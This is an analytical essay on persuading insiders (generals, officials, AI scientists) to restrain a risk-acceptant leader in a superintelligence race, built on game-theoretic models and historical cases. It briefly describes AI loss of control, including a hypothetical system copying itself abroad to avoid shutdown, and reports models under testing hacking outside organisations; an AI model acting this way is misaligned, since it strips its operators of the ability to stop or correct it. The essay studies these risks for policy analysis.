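# Splitting a risk-acceptant leader from cautious elites and scientists

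## The strategy and the assumptions it rests on

Superintelligence is AI that would far outdo people at nearly every kind of mental work. Many strategists expect the first state that builds it to gain a lasting advantage over all others, which gives governments a reason to race. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that such a race could end in defeat by a rival, in war, or in people losing control of the AI itself. Only the last of these risks is new to arms races, and most plans for stopping the race assume that it frightens whoever is in charge. The strategy of splitting a leader from cautious insiders is meant for a leader who does not fear losing control of the AI. It aims to convince the officers, officials and scientists around that leader of the danger so that they will restrain the leader.

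### Deterrence that counts on fear

The best-known plan is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, published it in March 2025 with the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. Under MAIM, rival states watch one another's most advanced AI projects and threaten to sabotage any that looks like a bid for dominance, starting with covert interference and cyberattacks and escalating to missile strikes on data centres if those fail. The clearest trigger is an "intelligence recursion", in which a huge number of AIs design their own successors with hardly any human involvement. Fear of losing control gives other states a reason to carry out the threat, and gives the racing state its own reason to stop. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that even a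 state's allies would worry about a recursion, because an AI that escaped would threaten them too.

Without the racing leader's fear, deterrence depends entirely on the threat of sabotage. But sabotage might fail, and a leader who likes long odds may take that bet too. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants states to forestall superintelligence altogether, lists seven conditions for deterrence. The last is that the other side responds to costs and benefits. On this account, a risk-averse government might drop a project with a good expected payoff because failure would waste an enormous investment or start a fight. But ambition, domestic pressure or a particular leader's psychology could push a government the other way.

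Hendrycks and Khoja have an answer. Suppose a rival does race at all costs. Escalating sabotage would still force it to spend heavily on protecting its data centres, and its refusal to talk would show everyone else what they were dealing with. That is a fair point about slowing a gambler down, though it leaves the gambler's mind unchanged. It may also overrate sabotage. In the tabletop exercises that MIRI describes, American and Chinese players often attacked each other's AI projects, and no mixture of spying, cyberattack and missile strikes ever halted the work. (The essay concedes that the sample is small.)

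MAIM has other problems. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that a nuclear attack is unmistakable, while progress towards superintelligence is gradual and has no obvious red line. According to AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), rivals could easily overestimate or underestimate each other's progress. Better monitoring might fix some of this, but it would not help against a leader who understands the danger and thinks the gamble is worth taking.

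Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, worked out how much fear a pause requires. In their game, two states each choose to race or to pause. A state that races gains speed but accepts a 15 per cent chance that its AI, if it wins, escapes. They measure the harm from an escape, C, against the benefit of winning safely, which counts as 1. If the rival pauses, a state does better to pause as well whenever

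C ≥ W/(1 − s) × (1 − e^(−B)) × L − 1.

W is the winner's advantage (1 means the winner takes all), s is the safety of a racing project (0.85), and L is the state's chance of losing when both sides behave alike. B is the boost from racing, which equals 1 − s divided by a measure of uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence at all. For two evenly matched states with everything at stake and low uncertainty (0.1), the threshold is about 1.6. If the rival keeps racing, the corresponding formula gives about 8.9.

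So a leader for whom an escape would be only as bad as victory is good (C = 1) races whatever the rival does. A minister in the same government who puts C at 3 would stop if the rival stopped, and a scientist who puts it at 10 would stop alone. The exact thresholds matter less than the fact that people in one government can fall on different sides of them, since the 15 per cent is a judgement drawn from surveys of AI researchers. Roussel and colleagues treat each nation as a single actor and leave the "nested games" inside it to future work. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* makes the same simplification about the United States and China. The insider strategy is based on disagreement within a government, which both analyses leave out.

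### Leaders, insiders and loss of control

A risk-acceptant leader prefers a gamble to a safe outcome that most people would choose. For example, a president might hear that a new AI system has a one-in-seven chance of escaping, and still order the engineers to switch it on because success would end a long rivalry.

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon tests attitudes to risk by offering a choice between half of whatever is in dispute and an even chance of all or nothing. In his example, two players can agree on how to split 100 dollars, or each can pay 20 dollars to fight, with an even chance of taking the whole pot. Fighting is worth 30 dollars on average, so two ordinary players both prefer any split between 31–69 and 69–31 to a fight. Now suppose one player values a big win so much that half the pot feels worth only a quarter of the whole.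 On a scale where the whole pot is 1 and fighting costs 0.2, a fight is still worth 0.3 to that player, but a sure share has to reach about 55 dollars to match it. An ordinary opponent can still make a deal with this player by offering a larger share. Two such players would together need about 110 dollars from a pot of 100, so they fight.

Fearon doubted that many real leaders are risk-acceptant. Such a leader resembles a compulsive gambler and keeps accepting bets that can be expected to destroy the state and the regime. Fearon offered only Hitler as a possible example. If Fearon is right, the strategy applies to few leaders, and outsiders could easily mistake a more common kind of leader for a risk-acceptant one.

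Some leaders race because they do not believe superintelligence is dangerous. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers are likely to dismiss it as science fiction while they have no concrete experience of it. Better evidence alone may persuade such a leader, and others can present it to the leader directly.

Others believe in the danger but fear the rival more. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a paper from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning Washington think tank, quotes the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying in September 2026, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." His argument is about China's behaviour, so we can't infer his appetite for risk from it. According to an article published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, Washington and Beijing both understand that the technology is unsafe, but each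 is more afraid of the other getting it first.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, gives the formal version, which seriously challenges any plan that works through fear. To simplify, let V be the prize for deploying first, q the chance of ruin and D the size of the ruin. Deploying first is worth (1 − q)V − qD. Waiting while the rival deploys is worth −qD, because it brings the same risk of ruin and no prize. The difference is (1 − q)V, which doesn't depend on D, so however terrible the catastrophe, it gives nobody a reason to wait.

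The result depends on the rival deploying anyway, and just as dangerously. In Roussel and colleagues' game, a pause lowers the chance of disaster, and the size of the disaster still affects the players' choice. Which game is right matters a great deal for the insider strategy. An official who reasons like Tan's players gains nothing by holding the leader back, however frightened the official is. A warning from abroad would then have to include some reason to think that the rival will hold back too.

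Insiders are the officers, officials and scientists whose work or support a leader needs. They include a general whose troops keep the leader in office, and the chief engineer of a state AI laboratory if the next training run cannot start without that engineer's team. A famous professor whom the government ignores is not an insider.

Loss of control is a situation in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop or correct it. For example, a system might copy itself to computers abroad when its developers try to switch it off, and keep running there. The Center for American Progress recounts less serious incidents. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American AI companies, each disclosed that models under internal testing had hacked outside organisations, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Both companies paused training and largely resumed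 after strengthening their safeguards. These incidents fit only the first half of the definition, because the companies could still correct the models, but they are much easier to show a sceptical general than a thought experiment is.

### Going round the leader

The strategy is to convince insiders that advanced AI could escape control, so that they restrain a leader who would otherwise go ahead. They might persuade the leader in a briefing or a private conversation. A ministry might cause delay by asking for more tests, or an engineer by reporting that the system is not ready. At the extreme, insiders might remove the leader through a party vote, a constitutional procedure or a coup.

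Others have already proposed parts of this strategy. Delaney suggests raising China's awareness of the risks of racing, as one policy for people who prefer MAIM to an American sprint. Helen Toner, who runs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, has said that the United States could influence China a great deal by honestly showing what it observes and how it responds. Both speak of China as a whole. The insider strategy requires working out who in Beijing would be listening, and who in Washington, since either capital could have the risk-acceptant leader.

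This strategy differs from espionage, in which a spy secretly works for a foreign government. Insiders who heed a warning have no obligation to the foreigners who issued it. They act for their country's sake or to stay alive, and the warning can be a published paper. The strategy also differs from killing the leader, which changes who governs without changing what anyone believes, and leaves a successor who may gamble too. Delaney's list of possible attacks under MAIM even includes assassinating leading AI researchers, whom this strategy is meant to convince.

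Popular revolt has a much larger audience than the insider strategy. Roussel and colleagues cite a poll in which 64 per cent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until someone shows that it is safe and controllable, and a protest movement could build on that opposition. The insider strategy can do without public support because it relies on a small number of people in the right posts, who may never speak publicly.

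Open negotiation deals with the leader directly. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping jointly affirmed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, as Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, recalls in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026). In May 2026 the American and Chinese heads of state agreed in Beijing to start an official dialogue on AI, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), a report from CISS, a security centre at Tsinghua University. The Center for American Progress wanted that dialogue to produce an emergency telephone line and an agreed definition of a "genuine security threat". Such talks are harder with a risk-acceptant leader, though by Fearon's arithmetic a bargain with larger concessions may still be possible. A government could try both approaches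 at once, but a leader who learns that the other side is trying to win over the generals may see this as little different from subversion and leave the talks.

### Five premises

The case for the strategy comes down to five claims.

1. Insiders fear the gamble more than the leader does.
2. They have the motive and the power to restrain the leader.
3. A warning can reach them from outside.
4. They would believe it.
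5. Contact with outsiders does not weaken or endanger them.

The argument fails if any one of these assumptions fails. Insiders who share the leader's taste for the gamble, or who fear the rival state more than the machine, will not want to restrain the leader. Those who do want to must have the power to act and be able to use it without losing everything they have. Selectorate theory, which explains leaders' survival by the size of the group they must keep loyal, bears on that choice. The need for a channel is less obvious, because insiders might reach the same conclusion unaided, perhaps after an accident in their own laboratory, and stop the leader themselves. That would be welcome, but outsiders would not have contributed to it. During the Cold War, the Pugwash conferences gave scientists from both blocs such a channel. Insiders must also believe the warning despite the obvious suspicion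 that a rival would like its competitor to slow down. And an insider whom colleagues come to regard as a foreign mouthpiece may lose the influence that made the contact worthwhile, or suffer something worse.

A chain of assumptions like this one can be unlikely to hold even when each assumption is probable, as Delaney's analysis of MAIM shows. He breaks the argument into three steps: China expects American superintelligence to disempower it, China therefore sabotages American projects, and the United States backs down. He gives them about 70, 60 and 60 per cent, each on the assumption that the earlier steps hold, which makes about 25 per cent for all three. Five premises at 80 per cent each would give 33 per cent, and an even chance of success would require about 87 per cent on each.

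The five premises are connected, so multiplying the figures this way is only safe if each one assumes that the earlier premises hold. Insiders who already fear the gamble will more readily believe a warning about it, which helps the strategy. Insiders' power probably works against it, since a leader has most reason to watch the foreign contacts of the people best placed to stop the gamble.

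## Why insiders may fear a gamble that their leader accepts

The first premise is that insiders fear the gamble more than their leader does. Suppose a president wants to switch on a powerful new AI system and the army's top general does not. They may disagree about the odds, with the president putting the chance that the system escapes at 1% and the general putting it at 20%. They may have different stakes, because the president would command the system afterwards and the general would gain little. Or they may have different tastes for risk, in which case the president would like the bet more even if they agreed on every probability and on what each of them would gain or lose.

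A warning about loss of control can correct a mistaken belief about the odds, but it does little to change a person's stakes or temperament. If the president and the general differ only in their beliefs, someone can simply brief the president. The insider strategy suits a narrower case, in which the leader's stakes or temperament favour the gamble and the insiders do not yet understand how dangerous it is.

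### Leaders with more to gain

In *Political Bias and War*, Jackson and Morelli built a model of war around unequal stakes. A decision-maker's political bias, B, is their share of the spoils of victory divided by the share of the country's wealth that they have at risk. Someone with a bias of 1 faces the same balance of gains and losses as the country as a whole.

Take two equally rich countries with an even chance of winning. War destroys a fraction C of each country's wealth, and the winner takes a fraction G of the loser's. A decision-maker then wants war if

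B > 1 + 2C/G.

Suppose war destroys 10 per cent of each country's wealth, the winner takes 20 per cent of the loser's, and each side has an even chance of winning. A person then prefers war only if their bias, which is their share of the spoils divided by their share of the country's wealth, is above 2. An official who holds 4 per cent of the wealth and would get 4 per cent of the spoils has a bias of 1 and prefers peace. A leader who holds 10 per cent and would get 25 per cent of the spoils has a bias of 2.5 and prefers war. They disagree even though both know the odds and neither has any special liking for risk.

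The gains can include power and personal glory as well as money. Jackson and Morelli stress that democratic leaders can have a positive bias too, for instance if a war at election time would help them keep office. The bias can also fall below 1. A president who would lose the next election over a defeat may be more cautious than other officials, and the insider strategy would then target the wrong people.

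The gap in stakes between a leader and insiders could be wider with superintelligence than in the wars Jackson and Morelli model. A leader who conquers a province has to share the gains with the people who govern and garrison it. A leader who kept control of a superintelligence might need very few people, and the generals and ministers who helped to build it could be dispensable. They would then gain little from success while still facing the full harm of a catastrophe. The head of the AI laboratory may reasonably expect a larger share of the gains, and would then have stakes much closer to the leader's.

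Insiders may, however, benefit from having a biased leader. In Jackson and Morelli's model, a country can pay another to stay at peace. If both sides can rely on the deal, at least one country does best to choose a biased leader, because the other side will pay more to avoid a fight. With the numbers above, an opponent with a bias of 1 would pay the leader with a bias of 2.5 to stay at peace. If both leaders have a bias of 2.5, both want the war and no payment prevents it. A foreign minister might therefore dread the launch of a dangerous AI system and still value the leader's reputation for being willing to launch it, since that reputation wins concessions. Such a minister would be reluctant to restrain the leader in public.

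### Leaders who need a long shot

Downs and Rocke (1994), in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*, trace some reckless choices to the way people hold leaders to account. A leader usually knows far more about a foreign crisis than the people who can remove him or her. Those people can't tell whether going to war was sensible at the time, so they judge by the result. Dismissing leaders who lose wars deters reckless wars, though it sometimes removes a competent leader who had bad luck. It also encourages what Downs and Rocke call gambling for resurrection. A leader whose war is going badly will lose office by stopping it but may keep office if the war turns around, and so fights on when well-informed citizens would stop.

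An AI race could produce the same behaviour. Suppose a leader has promised that the country will build superintelligence first, and it is now two years behind. If insiders threaten to replace the leader for losing the race, a dangerous shortcut becomes more attractive to the leader. They would do better to threaten removal for taking the shortcut. They would also have to act before the launch, because the government might not survive a loss of control over the AI.

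Goemans and Fey (2008), in *Risky but Rational*, get a similar result without assuming that the leader knows more than anyone else. Their leaders care only about staying in office, and their supporters cannot promise to keep a leader who does badly. The outcome of a dispute, x, runs from 0 (terrible) to 1 (excellent). In the simplest version, each of the n members of the selectorate, the people with some say in who leads, backs the leader with probability x, and the leader needs more than half of them. The leader's chance of surviving in office is then roughly

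Φ[√n × (x − ½)],

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the figure in brackets into a probability. With 200 members, a leader who settles for 0.4 has about an 8 per cent chance of survival. An even gamble between 0.2 and 0.6 has the same average outcome, but raises the chance to about 46 per cent. Now put the same leader in a better position. A settlement at 0.6 gives a 92 per cent chance of survival, while an even gamble between 0.4 and 0.8 cuts it to about 54 per cent. The person who gambles in the first case plays safe in the second.

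This partly answers Fearon's doubt that risk-acceptant leaders are common. Goemans and Fey reply that his argument concerns leaders who prefer risk at every level of success. Leaders who prefer it only when they are losing do not appear to be rare. The strategy may therefore apply more often than Fearon's argument implies, but for shorter periods, because a leader who stops losing could become cautious again.

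Their historical case is Germany's decision on 9 January 1917 to begin unrestricted submarine warfare, which its leaders knew would probably bring the United States into the First World War. By then they expected to lose a long war. They also expected a compromise peace to ruin them, because the public would get higher taxes and nothing to show for its sacrifices, and they refused to offer political reform as compensation. British leaders were confident of eventual victory. They were also willing to extend the vote, which gave them another way to reward the working class.

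The German case fits the first premise poorly. Generals and industrialists warned against an "insufficient peace" just as the politicians did, because their own privileges depended on the old order. The chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, had resisted the submarine campaign for months before giving way to the military commanders. These insiders would have learned nothing new from a foreign warning that the submarines would bring in the Americans. Britain had also given them a reason to gamble. As Goemans and Fey recount, David Lloyd George had said in his first speech as prime minister that the Prussian "military caste" was at the root of the war, and removing it was among Britain's main aims. Officers who expect a rival's victory to end their careers, or worse, will accept a lot of risk to avoid it.

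Leaders' choices also depend on what they expect to happen to them after losing office. Debs and Goemans, in *Regime Type, the Fate of Leaders, and War* (2010), argue that leaders concede more for peace when the outcome matters less to their hold on office and when losing office brings milder punishment. Chiozza and Goemans, in *Leaders and International Conflict* (2011), found that leaders at risk of violent removal were more likely to start conflicts, whereas the prospect of an ordinary exit had no such effect. A dictator who expects prison may therefore find it harder to accept coming second in an AI race than a president who expects a comfortable retirement. Many insiders' prospects fall between these two, because a new government can also use a competent general or engineer, unless it purges people who served the old one.

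### A worked gamble

The following figures are hypothetical. An AI project brings dominance with probability w, loss of control with probability q, and otherwise no change. The leader and one insider agree on both probabilities but value the outcomes differently.

| Outcome | Probability | Value to the leader | Value to the insider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance | w | 100 | 60 |
| No change | 1 − w − q | 20 | 50 |
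| Loss of control | q | 0 | 0 |

Cancelling the project leaves things as they are, which is worth 20 to the leader and 50 to the insider. The leader goes ahead if the gamble is worth more than that:

100w + 20(1 − w − q) > 20, which simplifies to q < 4w.

For the insider the condition is

60w + 50(1 − w − q) > 50, which simplifies to q < w/5.

If the chance of dominance is 30 per cent, the insider refuses the gamble once the chance of losing control passes 6 per cent. The leader would refuse only above 120 per cent. The chance of losing control can be at most 70 per cent here, because the probabilities must add up to 100, so the leader always accepts.

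The same conditions can be stated using only the cases in which the project produces something powerful enough either to win or to escape. The leader accepts the gamble if more than one in five of those cases is a win, while the insider requires more than five in six. The insider would barely accept an escape rate of 15 per cent, the figure that Roussel and colleagues used for a racing state that wins, and would refuse at 20 per cent.

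Now suppose the leader and the insider both start with a 30 per cent chance of dominance and a 5 per cent chance of losing control, and both favour the project. A foreign scientist then convinces them that the chance of losing control is 15 per cent and that the chance of no change is ten points lower than they thought. The insider now opposes the project, but the leader still favours it and would do so even if the chance of losing control were 40 or 60 per cent.

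To deter the leader, the warning must also lower the leader's estimate of the chance of winning. While that estimate is 20 per cent or more, no possible value of q would be enough. If the scientist can show that most of the expected victories would be escapes, so that w is 5 per cent and q is 30 per cent, the leader's limit on q falls to 20 per cent and the leader refuses as well. "It will not obey you" is therefore a much better argument for this leader than "it might kill us all".

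The values combine stakes with taste for risk, and nobody could separate the two from the table alone. The leader's 20 for no change might reflect a taste for risk or a well-founded fear of prison. If the leader fears prison, a credible promise of safe retirement might raise the 20 to 50. That would lower the highest risk the leader would accept, which no warning about q could do, and the leader would then refuse the gamble whenever loss of control was more likely than dominance.

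The insider's caution is just as fragile, because it depends on cancellation leaving things roughly as they are. Suppose the insider comes to believe that cancelling would let a rival pull ahead, which lowers the value of cancelling from 50 to 20. The insider's condition becomes q < 2w. With a 30 per cent chance of dominance, the insider would now accept an almost 60 per cent chance of losing control, and could be mistaken for someone who likes risk.

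### Officers and the use of force

Officers are reputed to be cautious about war, supposedly because they have seen it. Richard Betts's *Soldiers, Statesmen, and Cold War Crises* (1977), the best-known study of American military advice, compared what military chiefs and civilian officials recommended in crises after the Second World War. The chiefs were generally no keener than the civilians to start an intervention. Once one had begun, they tended to want more force and want it quickly.

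A longer run of data fits that pattern. *Veterans in U.S. Elite Reduce Military Force Initiation* summarizes research on American disputes from 1816 to 1992, which found that the United States was less likely to start a military conflict when more of its policymakers were veterans, but escalated further once a conflict had begun. It isn't obvious which half of this finding applies to AI. Launching an untested system looks like starting a conflict, but a general whose country has spent years and vast sums on the race may see the launch as the last step in a contest already under way.

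Evidence from outside the United States gives less support to the idea that officers are cautious. Sechser's *Are Soldiers Less War-Prone than Statesmen?* (2004) was the first quantitative test of military caution. It compared states under military rule with states under civilian control and found that the military governments were significantly more likely to start militarised conflicts. (Jessica Weeks later found juntas more belligerent than civilian regimes that place similar limits on their leaders.) Location may explain part of the difference. Armies seem more likely to take power in countries whose neighbours threaten their territory, and such countries might fight more often whoever governed them.

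Personal experience also matters. Horowitz and Stam (2012, later published as *How Prior Military Experience Influences the Future Militarized Behavior of Leaders*) examined more than 2,500 heads of state from 1875 to 2004. Leaders who had served in the armed forces without seeing combat were more likely to start disputes. Leaders who had seen combat were more likely to do so only where civilian control of the military was weak.

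These two studies concern soldiers who govern, and a general who has become president stands to gain and lose what any president does, so they do not show that a general who advises a civilian president is reckless. But they raise the possibility that officers' caution comes less from experience of battle than from their position. Sechser mentions one explanation from earlier scholarship, that officers have strong incentives to favour force but hold back when civilians can punish them for failure.

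If that explanation is right, a risk-acceptant leader is a problem, because such a leader may punish refusal more readily than failure. In *Rulers and Generals*, a formal model of command in wartime autocracies, the ruler suspects after some defeats that the general is less able than the available replacements, and will dismiss a general who refuses to attack. The general therefore gambles for resurrection, as a ruler might, by taking risks that sometimes end in decisive defeat. The head of a state AI laboratory that has fallen behind would be in much the same position. Asking for another three months of safety tests could look like an admission of incompetence, and the leader could find someone who would not ask.

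*Civil-Military Relations and Heterogeneity in Foreign Military Force* (2026) acknowledges that cross-national research on how relations between soldiers and civilians affect the use of force remains mixed. All of that research concerns armed force, which officers understand and expect to command. It is reasonable to guess that officers might fear an AI system that ignores orders more than they fear war, because it threatens their ability to command, but studies of invasions and border clashes cannot confirm this. On the existing evidence, an outsider has no good reason to assume that generals are more cautious than their leader simply because of their position.

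### Scientists, ambition and rivalry

There is direct evidence of how scientists view the risks of AI. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a survey that Katja Grace and colleagues conducted in late 2023 of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. One question asked how likely it was that humans would be unable to control advanced AI, causing human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median answer was 10 per cent and the mean was about 19 per cent. Yet about two-thirds of the researchers thought that good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones.

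Those answers predate the AI systems of 2025 and 2026, and only a minority of the invited researchers took part. Taken at face value, they show that worry about losing control is common in the field, but not that most researchers would refuse to build the system. In the worked gamble, the insider refuses when more than one in six of the powerful outcomes is an escape. The survey question is different, but a researcher who applied its median answer of 10 per cent to that gamble would go ahead, while one who applied the mean would refuse.

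Some of the unconcerned may not know the arguments. Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). While 78 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21 per cent had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all have reasons to acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. This is encouraging for a strategy based on warnings, because it suggests that warnings could still tell people something new. But the sample is small, and perhaps people who already worry are more likely to read about the subject.

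Fear also competes with ambition and rivalry, and the result can be hard to predict. In the summer of 1942 J. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon direct the Los Alamos laboratory, met with a group of physicists at Berkeley to discuss the atomic bomb. Edward Teller raised the possibility that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Hans Bethe's calculations made that look extremely unlikely, and the work went on. Although Teller had been among the first on the project to raise this danger, he became the most determined advocate of the far more powerful hydrogen bomb.

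Oppenheimer and Teller disagreed about whether to build the hydrogen bomb. In October 1949, after the first Soviet atomic test, a committee of scientists under Oppenheimer advised the US Atomic Energy Commission against a crash programme to develop it. The majority thought that the weapon could become an instrument of genocide, and that America's existing atomic bombs were enough to answer a Soviet hydrogen bomb. Teller, who had been working on the idea for years, believed that the Soviet Union would build the weapon regardless and campaigned for the programme. President Truman ordered the work to go ahead in January 1950. Both physicists understood how destructive the weapon would be, so a better briefing on that point would not have changed their minds. They disagreed about what the Soviet Union would do and what the United States stood to lose by waiting, and Teller's career ambitions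 were also tied to the programme.

Oppenheimer's caution also weakened. The design available in 1949 was unpromising, and doubts about whether it would work made it easier to oppose. In 1951 Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a design that clearly could work, and Oppenheimer stopped resisting. He told a security hearing in 1954 that when scientists see something "technically sweet" they go ahead, and argue about what to do with it only after they have succeeded. Scientists' caution about an AI project may similarly fade just as the system starts to work, when a leader most needs restraining.

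## When insiders gain by opposing a leader: selectorate theory

An insider who fears the gamble may still do nothing, because people who oppose a leader can lose their careers or their lives. The second premise is that insiders have the motive and the power to restrain their leader. Selectorate theory deals mostly with the motive. The political scientists Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, James Morrow, Randolph Siverson and Alastair Smith developed it partly to explain why leaders who govern badly often outlast leaders who govern well. In their account, backers support whichever leader they expect to leave them personally better off.

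### How leaders keep their backers

The theory describes every government by the size of two groups. The selectorate (S) is everyone who has at least a nominal say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition (W) is the part of the selectorate whose support the leader must keep. In a dictatorship that holds rigged elections, S may include every adult while W is a few dozen generals and party officials. In a democracy, W is usually closer to half of S.

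Leaders can reward their backers with public goods, such as national defence and the rule of law, which benefit everybody, and with private goods, such as cash, monopolies and well-paid posts, which go only to the coalition. *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) gives the example of a leader with 1,000 dollars, which would buy a public good worth 20 dollars to each person. Ten backers would rather split the money and get 100 dollars each, but 100 backers would get only 10 dollars each and would prefer the public good. Members of a small coalition therefore live much better than everyone else and have more to lose by leaving it.

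A challenger can try to win insiders over by promising to spend the whole budget on them, but cannot credibly promise to keep them afterwards. Leaders like and trust some people more than others, and in the model nobody knows whom a challenger will prefer until the challenger takes office and rebuilds the coalition. An insider who changed sides then has a W/S chance of a permanent place in it, where W is the number of backers a leader needs and S is the number of people they can be chosen from. This ratio is called the loyalty norm. If a leader needs 12 of 120 senior officers, an officer who defects has a one-in-ten chance of keeping a place under the next leader. If the leader needs 12 of 24, the chance is one in two.

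Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2018), in *Political Loyalty and Leader Health*, give the clearest version of the survival condition. An established leader, whose backers expect to keep their places, survives if

A + e ≥ B − d × (1 − W/S) × (Vin − Vout).

A is what a backer gets from the leader now, e is luck (a recession or a lost war makes it negative), and B is the most a challenger could give the backer now. Vin and Vout are the backer's later rewards inside and outside the coalition, and d is the weight the backer puts on later rewards.

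Suppose B is 150, Vin is 100, Vout is 20, d is 1 and luck is neutral. If W/S is 0.1, the leader's advantage over the challenger is 0.9 × 80, or 72, and rewards worth 78 are enough to keep the backer. If W/S is 0.5, the advantage falls to 40 and the leader has to provide 110. A leader with a low W/S can therefore keep backers with smaller rewards and save the difference for a crisis. Most autocracies combine a small coalition with a large selectorate. At first sight, then, the theory counts against the insider strategy in most of the countries where a leader faces few other checks.

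Removing a leader is not automatically easier in the United States. In the model, if replacing a leader takes more than half of the selectorate, the leader needs only enough supporters to block the change. Convicting an impeached president takes 67 of 100 senators, so a president who has lost the confidence of most senators can stay in office with the support of 34. The comparison is loose, because the model describes how leaders are chosen, not how they are tried.

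### A catastrophe that insiders would share

Backers stay loyal in this model because of what they expect to receive later. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith studied what happens when backers have reason to doubt those rewards because the leader is dying. The leader can't pay them after death, and a successor will probably bring in other people. If the leader in the example has an even chance of dying soon and W/S is 0.1, a loyal backer's chance of staying in the coalition falls from 100 to 55 per cent. The leader's advantage halves to 36, and keeping the backer takes 114 instead of 78.

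To test this, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith gathered the causes of death of 1,048 leaders who died within ten years of leaving office. Leaders close to death from a chronic illness such as cancer were nearly four times as likely as healthy leaders to lose office to domestic opponents. People around them would probably have noticed such an illness. Leaders close to a natural death from other causes were about 2.5 times as likely as healthy leaders to lose office this way. Economic growth also rose as chronically ill leaders approached death. This fits the theory, in which a sick leader has to provide more to keep support. It fits less well with the idea that sick leaders fall because they govern badly.

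The results have some weaknesses. The researchers had to infer what backers knew from how the leader eventually died. They counted retirements as regular removals, so some leaders may just have stepped down because they were ill. The effect was not clearly stronger in small coalitions, although the theory implies that loyalty there depends most on future private goods.

An escaped AI could be worse for insiders than a leader's death, since there might be no successor and no coalition to join. Selectorate theory does not cover that case. The following extension is a hypothetical illustration, with invented numbers. Let q be the chance that the leader's project ends in a catastrophe that leaves the insider with nothing. Otherwise a loyal insider keeps Vin. A revolt succeeds with chance s and stops the project, and the insider then has a W/S chance of a place in the new coalition. A failed rebel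 gets nothing. The insider stays loyal if

(1 − q) × Vin ≥ s × [(W/S) × Vin + (1 − W/S) × Vout].

With Vin at 100 and Vout at 20, the results are as follows.

| W/S | Chance that a revolt succeeds (s) | Value of revolting | Revolt pays if q exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50% | 14 | 86% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 28 | 72% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 30 | 70% |
| 0.5 | 90% | 54 | 46% |

When W/S is 0.1, even a revolt that is certain to succeed isn't worth joining until the chance of catastrophe passes 72 per cent, because the rebel will probably lose a comfortable position to someone the new leader likes better. The insider in the earlier worked gamble wanted the project cancelled once the chance of losing control passed 6 per cent. Insiders could therefore easily think the project is a terrible idea and still have no selfish reason to rebel.

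The leader can also pay frightened insiders more, as the dying leaders apparently did, so even a warning that badly frightens an insider might only raise his pay. In the last row of the table, if q is 50 per cent, loyalty is worth 50 and revolt 54, so the insider rebels. The leader could prevent this by raising the reward for loyalty from 100 to a little over 108.

The extension assumes that a successful revolt removes the danger. If a rival state will launch an equally dangerous system regardless, (1 − q) appears on both sides of the condition and cancels. Then, as in Tan's model, no value of q gives the insider a reason to rebel.

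It also assumes that the leader goes on rewarding insiders if the project works, even though the leader may no longer need them by then. Suppose an insider expects an even chance of being dropped after a success and ending up with 20 instead of 100. Loyalty is then worth only 60 × (1 − q). In the last row of the table, the value of q above which revolt is the better choice falls from 46 per cent to 10. In the first row it falls only from 86 to about 77, because the new leader would probably drop the insider too. For insiders who could expect decent treatment from a successor, "the leader will not need you afterwards" may be a more effective warning than "the system may escape". It is also an ordinary political argument, which they can judge without knowing anything about AI.

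### Speaking up and slowing down

Revolt is the most dangerous thing an insider can do, and most insiders have cheaper options. Suppose q is 20 per cent, which is too low for revolt to pay in any row of the table. An insider who speaks to the leader can lower it to 15 per cent, perhaps by getting one more safeguard approved. The leader may punish the insider, who would then fall from 100 to 20. Silence is worth 80 per cent of 100, or 80. If p is the chance of punishment, speaking is worth

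0.85 × (100 − 80p),

which is more than 80 only if p is below about 7 per cent.

That is not much protection under a leader who treats doubt as disloyalty. The limit depends heavily on how harsh the punishment is. If the insider were only moved to a duller job worth 80, they would gain by speaking as long as the chance of punishment was below about 29 per cent. The limit also depends on how far speaking lowers q. If it lowered q to 10 per cent, the limit under the harsher punishment would be about 14 per cent.

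Insiders can also gain by delaying. An engineer who asks for another round of tests may lower q only slightly, from 20 to 18 per cent. Even with the harsher punishment, the engineer does better by asking than by staying silent if the chance of punishment is below 3 per cent. A request for tests is also easy to defend as routine, unless the laboratory has already fallen behind.

Insiders can also restrain a leader by failing to help. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith mention the Shah of Iran in 1979 and Ferdinand Marcos of the Philippines in 1986, two chronically ill rulers who fell to mass movements. They argue that supporters do the unpleasant work of putting down protests because they expect to be rewarded for years to come, and may do nothing once they no longer expect it. In an AI project, officials might stop chasing suppliers for late equipment, or engineers might stop working weekends, and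 a leader would find it hard to punish them for a lack of enthusiasm.

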